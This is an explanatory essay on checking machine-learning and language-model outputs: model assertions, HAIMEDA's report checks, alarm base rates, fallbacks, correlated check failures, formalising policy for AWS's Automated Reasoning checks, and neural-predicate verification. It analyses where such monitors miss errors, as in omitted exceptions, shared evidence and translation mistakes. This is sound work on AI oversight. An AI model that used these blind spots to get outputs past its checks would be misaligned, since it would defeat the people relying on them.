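*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes short programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious an error seems to be. A score of zero means the program found no problem. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, so one assertion fires if a model's reading of a heart trace changes from one class to another and back within 30 seconds. Another assertion compares two models in a self-driving car, one using a camera and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser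 pulses. If the lidar model detects a vehicle where the camera model detects none, at least one of them is wrong, but the assertion doesn't show which.

Such a program can trigger an immediate response, such as shutting down an autopilot, or just write to a log. Kang and colleagues tested six assertions by manually inspecting 50 random flagged cases for each. Between 88% and 100% of the cases contained a model error. In street video, the assertions found errors among detections in which the model's confidence was around the 94th percentile, which a monitor that looks only for uncertain cases would have missed. They don't report how many errors the assertions missed.

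A lender can monitor the monthly count of rule violations without waiting to learn how the loans turn out. Suppose the lender's check blocks 60 proposed approvals in a typical month. If the blocks are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7. A control chart with its upper limit three standard deviations above the mean would then raise an alarm above 83, so 88 blocks in March would trigger it.

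The number of wrongly proposed approvals can rise even if the model is no worse than before. In February, 1,500 applicants had payments above the limit of 40% of income, and the model wrongly proposed to approve 4% of them, or 60. In March there were 2,200 such applicants, and the same rate would give 88. The lender should therefore track the rate among these applicants as well as the count. It should also count violations in the model's proposals before the check removes any, because a monitor that receives only the released loans will report zero violations however bad the model becomes.

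### HAIMEDA: reports on damaged medical devices

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a working system, HAIMEDA, that combines several of these designs. It helps a German engineer write reports on damaged medical devices. He is a sworn expert witness whose reports go to insurers, courts and public authorities. His duty of confidentiality means the case files can't leave his premises, so the system runs on a single desktop computer, with an 8-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained further on 899 past reports from his field.

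The first check is a gate. Before the model drafts an account of the damage, a program tests whether the file contains enough facts to keep the model from inventing them:

$$(\text{type} \wedge \text{serial number} \wedge \text{category}) \;\vee\; (\text{category} \wedge \text{damage description} \wedge \text{party})$$

The first bracket requires a full technical identification of the device. The second requires only enough facts to ground a narrative, which are the category of device, what happened to it and who is involved. The model may write the draft only if at least one bracket holds. If the serial number is missing, the first fails, but the second can still hold. Less serious gaps only produce a warning. The formula checks only whether the facts are present, so a file with a mistyped serial number passes.

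After the model has written a chapter, a second program extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers from both the source file and the draft and compares them. They must match exactly except for formatting, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date, but a serial number with one wrong character counts as an error. An item that appears only in the draft may be invented, and the model may have left out an item that appears only in the source.

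Sentences need a looser comparison because a correct report can phrase a fact in many ways. For each pair of statements, the program computes five similarity scores. Two measure overlap in words and keywords, one gives more weight to rare words, and two compare numerical representations of meaning. The weighted average of all five is the combined score, and their agreement determines a confidence score. At the default setting, the basic thresholds for a match are a combined score above 45% and a confidence score above 40%. The system shows discrepancies to the expert, who corrects them, makes the final decision on everything that passes the gate, and signs the report.

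The researchers ran 100 tests on each component, using correct statements from real reports, versions with swapped values or added plausible falsehoods, and versions with critical information removed. People had marked the right answers by hand.

| Check | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
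| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The abstract gives "over 83%" for structured items, while the detailed results give 83%. Exact matching still missed 17% of the invented values, probably because a program has to recognise a serial number in a sentence before comparing it. Sigloch and Benzmüller say that the results depend on how well their text patterns cover the domain. Free text is harder still, because a plausible falsehood can differ from the truth by one word, as in "the pump failed before a fall" instead of "the pump failed after a fall".

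The researchers planted the errors in these tests, so detection rates may be higher or lower for errors that the model makes on its own.

The three reports written with the system took 30% less time to produce than the three written without it. Writing time halved, but the final review took twice as long. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that a test with one expert in one field can't show how well the system would work elsewhere. They didn't test each component's contribution separately or examine whether the expert had begun to accept drafts uncritically. Their tests included correct statements, but they don't report how often the checks flagged these, so readers can't tell how many warnings the expert has to read for each real error.

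### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1% of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. In general, if a share $w$ of decisions is wrong, and the check flags a share $d$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the right ones, the share of flags that are correct is

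$$\frac{w\,d}{w\,d + (1-w)\,f}$$

Catching more of the wrong decisions hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the check caught all 100 wrong decisions, that share would be 17%. If it still caught 90 but flagged only 0.5% of the right decisions, the share would rise to 65%.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. If 10% of decisions were wrong, two-thirds of the same check's flags would be correct. This is a reason for caution about the 88–100% that Kang and colleagues measured. Their television footage, for example, came from segments already known to be problematic, so the same assertion might do worse on ordinary ones.

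When most flags are wrong, a loan officer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may also start to dismiss every flag, as clinicians often do with medication alerts. If the officer acts on only half of the 90 correct flags, the check and the officer together stop 45 of the 100 wrong decisions.

An exact rule check on reliable data doesn't have this problem. Every approval it flags exceeds the 40% limit, although some of those borrowers would have repaid.

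### After a block

When a check blocks decisions automatically, each false alarm stops a sound decision. In the example above, the lender stops 495 sound decisions to prevent 90 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does more than 5.5 times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

A loan check easily satisfies that condition. A false block delays the applicant by a day or two while an officer reads the file, and a bad loan can cost the lender thousands. If the same check screened doses of an urgent drug, a false block could leave a patient untreated for an hour. If that delay does a third as much damage as a wrong dose, the harm ratio is only 3, and the check hurts more patients than it protects.

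A fallback therefore has to be safe itself, and doing nothing often isn't. If the controller fails when the hot water tank holds 50 litres, the tank can fill in 25 seconds if the valve stays open, or run dry in 50 seconds if it stays closed. No fixed setting works, so the fallback has to be another controller that keeps reading the level.

Könighofer and colleagues note that designers also need a plan for when the system has left the region where safety is guaranteed. They suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk. Many fixed actions are safe only for a while. For example, a drone that hovers after a fault is safe until its battery runs low, so someone has to decide where it lands.

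Fallbacks that depend on people have limited capacity. If an officer reviews 585 flagged files a month and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes 146 hours, nearly a full-time job. A fault that tripled the number of flags would leave most of the files in a queue and those applicants without a decision.

### When two checks miss the same error

A lender worried about missed errors may add a second check. If each check misses 10% of wrong decisions and their failures are independent, only 1% of wrong decisions get past both. But the failures may not be independent, as with Butler and Finelli's programs.

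Suppose the lender has made 1,000 wrong decisions, 100 of them because of forged payslips. Each check misses 82 of the 100 forgeries, because a forged file looks sound, and only 18 of the other 900 errors. Each check thus misses 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Even if the two fail independently within each group, the number that get past both is

$$100 \times 0.82^2 + 900 \times 0.02^2 \approx 68$$

Both checks miss 6.8% of wrong decisions, almost seven times the 1% found by multiplying their separate miss rates. If the lender knows only that each check misses 10%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and at 10% the second check catches nothing that the first missed. The second check may also add false alarms. If each check flags 5% of right decisions, the two together flag between 5% and 10%.

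Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. In the tank, the learned controller, the shield and the fallback controller may all read one level sensor. If the sensor sticks at 50 litres, all three will treat a nearly full tank as half empty. Zheng and colleagues point out that an error made in turning sensor data into symbols can have the right format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. Probability bounds can account for known error rates in these symbols, but they must also allow for errors that occur together.

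Checks can also fail for the same reason. Sigloch and Benzmüller decided against asking a language model to check its own reports because, they argue, the check would inherit the biases that produced the errors. Using a different method for the second check may help, but using different evidence helps more. For example, a query to the employer's payroll system may expose a forged payslip that both checks accepted. The camera and lidar comparison works on this principle, but it can still miss a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, because neither sensor can detect the cyclist and the two models then agree.

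A lender that accepts a joint miss rate of 1% can measure it, unlike the extreme rates that Butler and Finelli considered. It can run both checks on 1,000 decisions it knows were wrong and count how many pass both. But the sample won't include undiscovered forgeries, which are the errors both checks are most likely to miss.

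## Turning written policy into formal rules

All of a lender's rule checks depend on formalisation, the translation of its written policy into logic. When a loan passes, the solver has proved that the recorded facts and the decision satisfy the formal rule. The loan complies with the policy only if the formal rule is also faithful to that policy:

$$\text{rule} \models \text{policy}$$

A solver can't prove that the formal rules match the written policy, because the policy exists only in English and its meaning depends on what its writers intended. If the translation is wrong, a proof that a decision follows the rules is still correct, but it doesn't show that the decision follows the written policy.

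Suppose page 2 of the lender's policy sets the usual limit of 40% of verified income. Page 9 lowers it to 30% for applicants whose employment contract ends before the loan does. An engineer formalises page 2 and overlooks page 9. The rule should have been

$$\text{approve} \Rightarrow \text{verified} \;\wedge\; \text{payments} \le 0.40 \times \text{income} \;\wedge\; (\text{contract ends early} \Rightarrow \text{payments} \le 0.30 \times \text{income})$$

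but the program lacks the last condition. An applicant earns 4,000 a month, has a year left on her contract, and wants a three-year loan with payments of 1,400, or 35% of her income. The solver proves that the approval satisfies the engineer's rule, although the policy forbids the loan. If 90 of March's 6,000 approvals are like this one, the lender's records show 6,000 passes and no violations.

If the engineer had overlooked an exception that allows more lending, the check would have blocked permitted loans and applicants or loan officers would probably have complained, whereas few people complain about getting a loan they should have been refused.

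### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted exception | The 30% limit for short contracts is missing | Forbidden loans pass |
| Wrong scope | The policy covers increases to existing loans, but the program checks only new loans | Nobody checks the increases |
| Ambiguous term | "Income" could mean income before or after tax | Payments of 1,500 are 37.5% of 4,000 before tax, but 50% of 3,000 after tax |
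| Conflicting rules | One rule forbids approvals above 40%, and another requires the lender to approve every existing customer | No decision complies for an existing customer at 45% |
| Outdated law | A regulator lowers the limit to 35%, but the program still uses 40% | Unlawful loans pass |

A solver can find conflicting rules automatically by searching for a case in which every possible decision breaks at least one rule. The other errors can leave the specification consistent, so a person has to compare it with the written policy or the current law to find them.

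### How Amazon's service formalises a policy

Language models have made formalisation much cheaper. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses them in a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give the details in a later version of the same paper. The service first turns the policy into a set of variables and rules, called a policy model:

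1. It splits the document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express and writes them as variables and rules. If the output is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The service combines the passages, merging variables that have similar descriptions and removing duplicate rules.
4. People can review and correct the result, but this step is optional.

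A statement and its exception may be in different passages, and An and colleagues found that the service repeatedly failed to connect them. Ryanair's refund policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The service turned the opening statement into a rule with no exceptions, and made a separate rule granting refunds to passengers whom the airline had refused to board. When the researchers submitted a correct answer about such a passenger, the service reported a contradiction and listed both rules, so a reviewer could see where to look. If the language model had missed the exception and made no rule for it, the service would have found no contradiction.

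Reviewers can read the rules in plain English, run a program that looks for contradictions and unused variables, and write test questions with known answers. A solver can also generate scenarios for them to judge, but only from the variables in the policy model. If the lender's model has no variable for the end of an employment contract, none of the generated scenarios will include a contract ending, so they won't reveal that the 30% limit is missing.

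According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the service can now work out what changes a policy model needs to pass a customer's tests. The revised model may still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Reading every rule carefully is a stronger safeguard, but in one trial a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take 49 hours to read at two minutes each.

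### How it checks an answer

Once the policy model is ready, the service can check answers. Suppose a customer with a verified income of 4,000 asks the lender's chatbot for a loan with payments of 1,800, and the chatbot replies that she can't have it. Three language models each translate the exchange into premises (her income and the payments) and a conclusion ("not approved"). A solver compares the translations by meaning, since two different formulas can be equivalent. The service then scores its confidence in each claim as the share of translations that support it. By default, all three must support the claim.

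There are seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When the service returns it |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translations | The policy model has no variables for the content |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model |
| Invalid | The rules and premises prove the answer false |
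| Valid | The rules and premises prove the answer true |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false |

The chatbot's refusal is "valid" because payments of 1,800 exceed the limit of 1,600. If the customer had asked about payments of 1,200 and the chatbot had promised her the loan, the verdict would have been "satisfiable", because the lender's rule restricts approvals but never requires one. The service tests for "impossible" before "valid" because contradictory rules imply every conclusion, including both "approved" and "not approved".

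An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission fees. A chatbot wrongly tells a senior visitor that $35.40 isn't enough for admission in the low season. Admission normally costs $35.75, after a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. If the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9, the discount falls to 25%, but the total cost drops to $35.34. Two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer. The service found the cheaper option and returned "satisfiable".

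However, that verdict depends on how the service interpreted an ambiguous term. The park's policy taxes "the final expense", which the service took to mean what the visitor pays after using credit. If the tax instead applies to the full admission fee of $38.13, the visitor needs $35.94, and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic is correct on either reading, but the solver can't determine which one the park meant.

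### What "over 99% soundness" measures

In logic, a sound method never proves a false conclusion. An and colleagues use the word for a measured rate:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

They tested the service on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, with answers that hold only under stated conditions. They started with 391 labelled questions from 59 documents and created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They ran each answer through the service three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had reviewed.

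The service approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was $1 - 10/1{,}689$, or 99.4%. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%.

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
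| Three language-model judges agreeing | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 274 | 991 | 83.8% |

The judges are language models asked directly whether an answer is right. SelfCheckGPT checks a model's responses for inconsistencies with one another, and FACTS Grounding uses a language model to judge whether the source supports an answer. Of the methods tested, only Amazon's service and LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, reached the researchers' target of 99%. LINC produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 runs.

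A system can score well on soundness in this sense by approving very little, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues therefore also report the share of correct answers approved. Someone who acts on a "valid" verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 were wrong, or about one in 18.

That share depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the test answers were wrong. If a real chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time, and the service approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, it would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones out of 10,000. About one approval in 160 would then be wrong, and about 8,080 correct answers would go unapproved.

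The 10 wrong approvals show that the result is not a logical guarantee. The solver proves only that a translated answer follows from a translated policy, and language models produced both translations. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* acknowledges that translation errors can cause incorrect "valid" results and advises customers to check the translation first.

Comparing three translations reduces wrong approvals, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. With one translation, the service approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, and with three it approved 10. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together about once in 9,000 cases, and the test would have produced far fewer than one wrong approval on average. One reason for the difference is that all three translations use the same policy model, so they all miss any exception that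 it omits.

The test is also too small to establish the 99% figure firmly. The 1,689 decisions came from 563 examples run three times each, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, 10 errors would be compatible with a true error rate of 0.3% to 1.1%. An and colleagues add that wrong answers created by editing may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

Several hours of human review improved the results on Ryanair's policy. In a test with 62 answers, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. But only 18 of the answers were wrong, so a true false-approval rate as high as 15% could still have produced no wrong approvals. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third were new to them.

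### Vendor claims and independent tests

Almost all the researchers work for AWS, which sells the service, and their version of the dataset is not public. AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), without explaining how it measured this, and repeated the "up to 99% accuracy" figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). But in the paper, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42% on the main test and 61% with the reviewed Ryanair policy. The service can have high soundness despite this low accuracy because most of its errors are failures to approve correct answers.

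Independent tests are scarce and informal. In tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), a consultant tried the service on a fictional company that insures people against zombies and vampires. The service labelled a correct answer about a customer with 51 zombies "valid" in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. The consultant describes the data as identical, although the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held"). The trial used too few questions to give an error rate, but it shows that a formal check can produce unstable verdicts when a language model translates its input.

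An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because a language model can revise it using the service's feedback, or a person can take over. On reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. The gain was smaller on the ConditionalQA questions, where ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%. After those ten rounds, the service had approved answers to one of the 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents, compared with 9 to 14 for the other methods. The argument is convincing for a business that can afford to send most answers to staff, but a chatbot saves such a business less money.

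### Testing the translation itself

One way to test a formalisation without a reference version is to translate it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model translate a rule into logic, then into English, then into logic again. If a solver finds that the two formulas are not logically equivalent, at least one step has changed the meaning.

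Amrollahi and colleagues tried this with two language models on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Rules that failed the test drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, as estimated by a separate model that compared the English versions. But they acknowledge that both formulas can agree and still be wrong. If the first translation drops the lender's 30% limit, the English version made from it will lack the limit too, and the second formula will match the first. Comparing the new English with the original might reveal the omission, but that comparison is a model's estimate, not a proof.

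Acar and Goldweber (2026), who also work for AWS, propose in *Safe Autoformalization* to look for two formulas instead of one exact translation. Any decision that satisfies a sufficient formula complies with the policy. A necessary formula is one that every compliant decision satisfies, so any decision that fails it breaks the policy. Suppose the lender's policy limits payments to 40% of income without specifying whether that means income before or after tax, and an applicant earns 4,000 before tax and 3,000 after. Payments of up to 1,200 comply on both readings, so the program can pass them. Payments above 1,600 break the limit on both, so the program can block them. A loan officer can decide about the loans in between. However, the guarantee depends on a language model correctly identifying which formulas are sufficient or necessary.

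Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. *Position* (2026) argues that a sound solver still certifies everything it accepts, even if a language model supplies the formulas, and cites a system that solved 95% of the problems in a math benchmark this way. But that benchmark starts from theorems that people have already written in formal language, whereas in policy work the formal statement itself is in doubt. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, calls checking the meaning of a translation an open challenge. Solvers give rigorous but partial feedback, while language models can assess the full meaning but without any guarantee.

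AWS's newer service, Greenlight, checks the actions of AI agents instead of a chatbot's answers. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight drafts rules from company documents, flags conflicts, and, before people approve a rule, shows which past actions it would have blocked. LoanLogics, a mortgage-auditing company, wants to use it to check agents against thousands of lending policies. An agent's action typically has fixed fields, such as an amount and an account number, so the check should need less translation of free text, although the rules can still be wrong.

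ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". But in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, another AWS speaker acknowledges that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified.

### Checking benefit decisions against the law

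Public agencies face the same problem with statutes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) checks the explanations that Californian counties give for decisions about CalFresh, the state's food assistance programme. A language model translates the regulations and the county's explanation into logic, and a solver tests whether the regulations, explanation and outcome are consistent. If they aren't, it lists the provisions involved. An inconsistency means the explanation doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be right.

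The evaluation used 50 cases reconstructed from public records of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Reversing the outcome of each case produced 50 inconsistent ones, such as an approval paired with "income exceeds the limit". The framework classified about 98% of the 100 cases correctly, and its only errors involved student status.

It was worse at identifying the provision at issue. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed provisions that were right) and recall (the share of right provisions that it listed), ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If it always listed the right provision in the income cases, about one in three of the provisions it listed was right.

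The reversed cases are also easy, because an explanation about excessive income can't support an approval. A real explanation is more likely to fail because it uses the wrong limit or ignores an exception, and the framework's own income rule appears to ignore one. As printed in the paper, the rule makes any household above the gross income limit ineligible. But according to a hearing decision in the appendix, the test does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. The claimant in that hearing lived alone and was neither disabled nor over 60, so the omission made no difference. The same explanation would pass the check if a county gave it to a 70-year-old, even though the law doesn't support it.

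The income limits in the same decision applied only until September 2020, so a specification also has to record the dates when each figure applies.

### Terms that resist formalisation

Some policies are hard to formalise because they were written to leave room for judgement. The CalFresh rules count income that a household can "reasonably anticipate". One claimant earned about $728 a month from his job and received about $1,950 in unemployment benefit, which he testified might soon end. With the benefit, his income was above the limit, but without it he would have been well below. A solver can compare either total with the limit, but it can't determine whether he could reasonably expect the benefit to continue.

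Clinical policies also contain terms that require judgement. For example, a hospital might require doctors to stop an antibiotic when it is no longer "clinically appropriate". An engineer could replace the phrase with a seven-day limit, but the check would then block treatment for a patient who needs ten days and allow a full week for a patient who should have stopped after three. The engineer could instead require a doctor to record that the treatment is appropriate. The record would show who made the judgement and when, but not whether it was right.

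Some vague terms can be made more precise. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that reviews contracts against company policies, and finds that the main difficulty is turning vague wording into explicit conditions. Tighter rules raised the accuracy of the system's language model from 76.1% to 84.4%. When a term remains open, the case usually goes to a person. *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations* (Nihill, 2026) reports that Byron Cook, who leads the group, considers automated reasoning less helpful in ambiguous situations and likewise leaves it to people to decide what should be true.

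Sending cases to people works only if the system identifies which ones need judgement. A language model may turn "clinically appropriate" into an ordinary yes-or-no variable and treat a user's claim that a treatment is appropriate as a fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may find the claim valid.

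If every case involves an open term, people have to review every case. A solver can reduce this work by testing whether the judgement affects the outcome. In the CalFresh case it does, so an official has to decide whether the unemployment benefit will continue. If the claimant's wages alone had exceeded the limit, he would have failed the income test either way, and the official could have skipped the question.

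## When a rule depends on a learned model's reading of the facts

The rule "stop at a stop sign" leaves less room for judgement than "clinically appropriate", but a program can check it only with information about whether there is a stop sign. In a driverless car, that information comes from a neural network that processes camera images. A predicate whose truth value comes from a learned model is called a neural predicate. The lender uses one if a model classifies a payslip as genuine or not from a photograph, and HAIMEDA uses one when its similarity scores determine whether two statements match.

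Engineers can't avoid relying on the neural network by defining a stop sign in logic, because the definition would have to describe, in pixels, every position, shape and angle a sign could have (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*).

### Reference networks inside the rule

Xie and colleagues propose putting a second network into the rule itself. Let $f$ be the network that drives the car, and let $g$ be a reference network trained only to recognise stop signs. The rule becomes

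$$\forall x:\ g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

A verifier translates both networks into conditions on the same picture $x$. It then searches for a picture in which $g$ detects a sign and $f$ doesn't slow the car. This needs little new software, and the researchers adapted their tool from Marabou, an existing verifier.

If the verifier finds no such picture, it has proved that the two networks agree in one respect. Actual stop signs enter the proof only through $g$. The car can still drive past a sign, but only if $g$ misses it too:

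$$P(\text{sign present, car doesn't slow}) \le P(\text{sign present, } g \text{ misses it})$$

If $g$ misses one sign in 200, the proof guarantees that the car fails to brake for at most one in 200. If $g$ never detected anything, any car would satisfy the rule. The guarantee for the car is therefore partly statistical, because somebody has to measure $g$'s miss rate on labelled pictures. False detections also matter, because $f$ must brake whenever $g$ classifies a red balloon as a sign.

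Xie and colleagues recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different design, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks, so that every manufacturer would face the same test. But if the official network failed to recognize a sign, no manufacturer's proof would cover that sign.

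Xie and colleagues tried the method on 2,200 tasks with small pictures of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The sign pictures measured 16 by 16 pixels, and no network had more than three hidden layers of 35 neurons. In 50 of the tasks, the main network had to name a particular traffic sign whenever the reference network recognised it, and the verifier proved all 50. The other tasks ended in counterexamples, except one that timed out. Nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the rules, and the researchers suspect that the low resolution explains the 50 proofs. They don't report how accurate the reference networks were, so the proofs don't show that either network in a pair recognised signs reliably.

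Counterexamples are often useless for debugging because a verifier that can return any picture tends to return one that looks like random noise. The researchers therefore added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical pictures, and accepted only counterexamples that it could reproduce closely. These looked much more like handwritten digits, but the test for whether a picture is typical is another neural predicate, with errors of its own.

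### Reasoning shortcuts

Developers can train a stop-sign detector on pictures that people have labelled "sign" or "no sign". But labelling every fact is expensive, so many neuro-symbolic systems learn from decisions alone. The developer supplies the rule and the correct decisions, and training adjusts the network until the facts it outputs lead to those decisions. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the decisions are correct but the facts don't mean what their names suggest. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem.

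A later survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), illustrates this problem with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports "red light" for both, every decision is still correct under that rule. But if the developer reuses the network with a rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the car could fail to stop for a pedestrian that the network reports as a red light.

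| In the picture | Network reports | Decision under the original rule | Decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

Before the rule changes, neither the formal check nor the statistical monitor detects a problem, because each decision satisfies the rule given the reported facts and matches the correct decision. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the network already fits such data perfectly.

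A lender could have the same problem. Suppose it trains a network on scanned loan files and correct decisions, with a rule that approves an applicant exactly when her income is verified and her payments are within the limit. The network may swap the two facts and report "income not verified" whenever payments are too high. The system still refuses the right people, but it tells an applicant with too much debt to send a payslip the lender already has. If the lender later waives verification for existing customers, the system will start approving existing customers with too much debt.

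Whether a shortcut is possible depends partly on the rule. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use four pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network must assign each picture a different digit, and the rule requires the digits assigned to the pictures of 0 and 3 to add up to 3, as well as those assigned to the pictures of 1 and 2. Of the 24 possible assignments, eight satisfy the rule, but only one is correct. Labelling the picture of 1 leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four, which would be correct only if pictures could share a digit.) Labelling the picture of 0 as well leaves only the correct one.

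Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that lists the alternative assignments and adds conditions until only the intended one is left. They also proved that deciding whether a set of rules excludes every shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Their analysis requires explicit rules and a developer who knows the intended meanings.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports any traffic light never breaks the rule that a light can't be red and green at once.

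The most direct remedy is to label some of the facts themselves. Adding emergencies to the car's training data would also help, because the network would then have to tell pedestrians from red lights to get the decisions right. Some methods tie each concept to a single labelled example. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), this provably reduces shortcuts under mild conditions, but developers must design a new training penalty by hand for each task. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent shortcuts without much labelling.

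Shortcuts also weaken proofs like those of Xie and colleagues. If a reference network learned the concept "pedestrian" from driving decisions alone, a proof that the car always stops for a "pedestrian" may not cover the people on the road. A developer who wants to rely on the proof needs a sample of images in which a person has marked the pedestrians.

### Proving that a network and its logic are robust together

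The rules so far treat a fact as true or false, but networks usually output probabilities. Probabilistic logic keeps these and computes the probability that a rule holds. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, use a car that must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. One network detects red lights and cars, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. Suppose the outputs are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. The rule holds if the car brakes, or if it accelerates and the road is clear:

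$$0.7 + 0.3 \times (1-0.6) \times (1-0.8) = 0.724$$

Manginas and colleagues want to prove that this probability stays above 0.5 when every pixel changes slightly. These changes turn each output into a range. For example, the probability of braking might lie between 0.6 and 0.8, of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and of a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest probability of satisfying the rule always occurs when each output is at one end of its range, but with $n$ outputs there may be $2^n$ combinations of ends to try. For each combination, the verifier has to add up the probabilities of all the situations that satisfy the rule, which can itself take very long. They prove that the problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\#\mathrm{P}}$-hard, so it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems such as the one Reluplex solves.

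To avoid this, the researchers first compile the rules into a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach this to the networks' outputs, so that a standard verifier can treat everything as one large network and pass ranges through it from the pixels to the final probability. In the example, the lowest possible probability is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.612$$

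The faster method handles braking and accelerating as separate ranges. It therefore combines the lowest value for braking, 0.6, with the lowest for accelerating, 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. Its result, 0.606, is slightly too low but still above 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

In a test on adding up handwritten digits, the fast method lost little accuracy. With sums of five digits and a small change to the pixels, it proved 76.7% of cases robust, compared with 78.3% for a slower method that treated the logic exactly.

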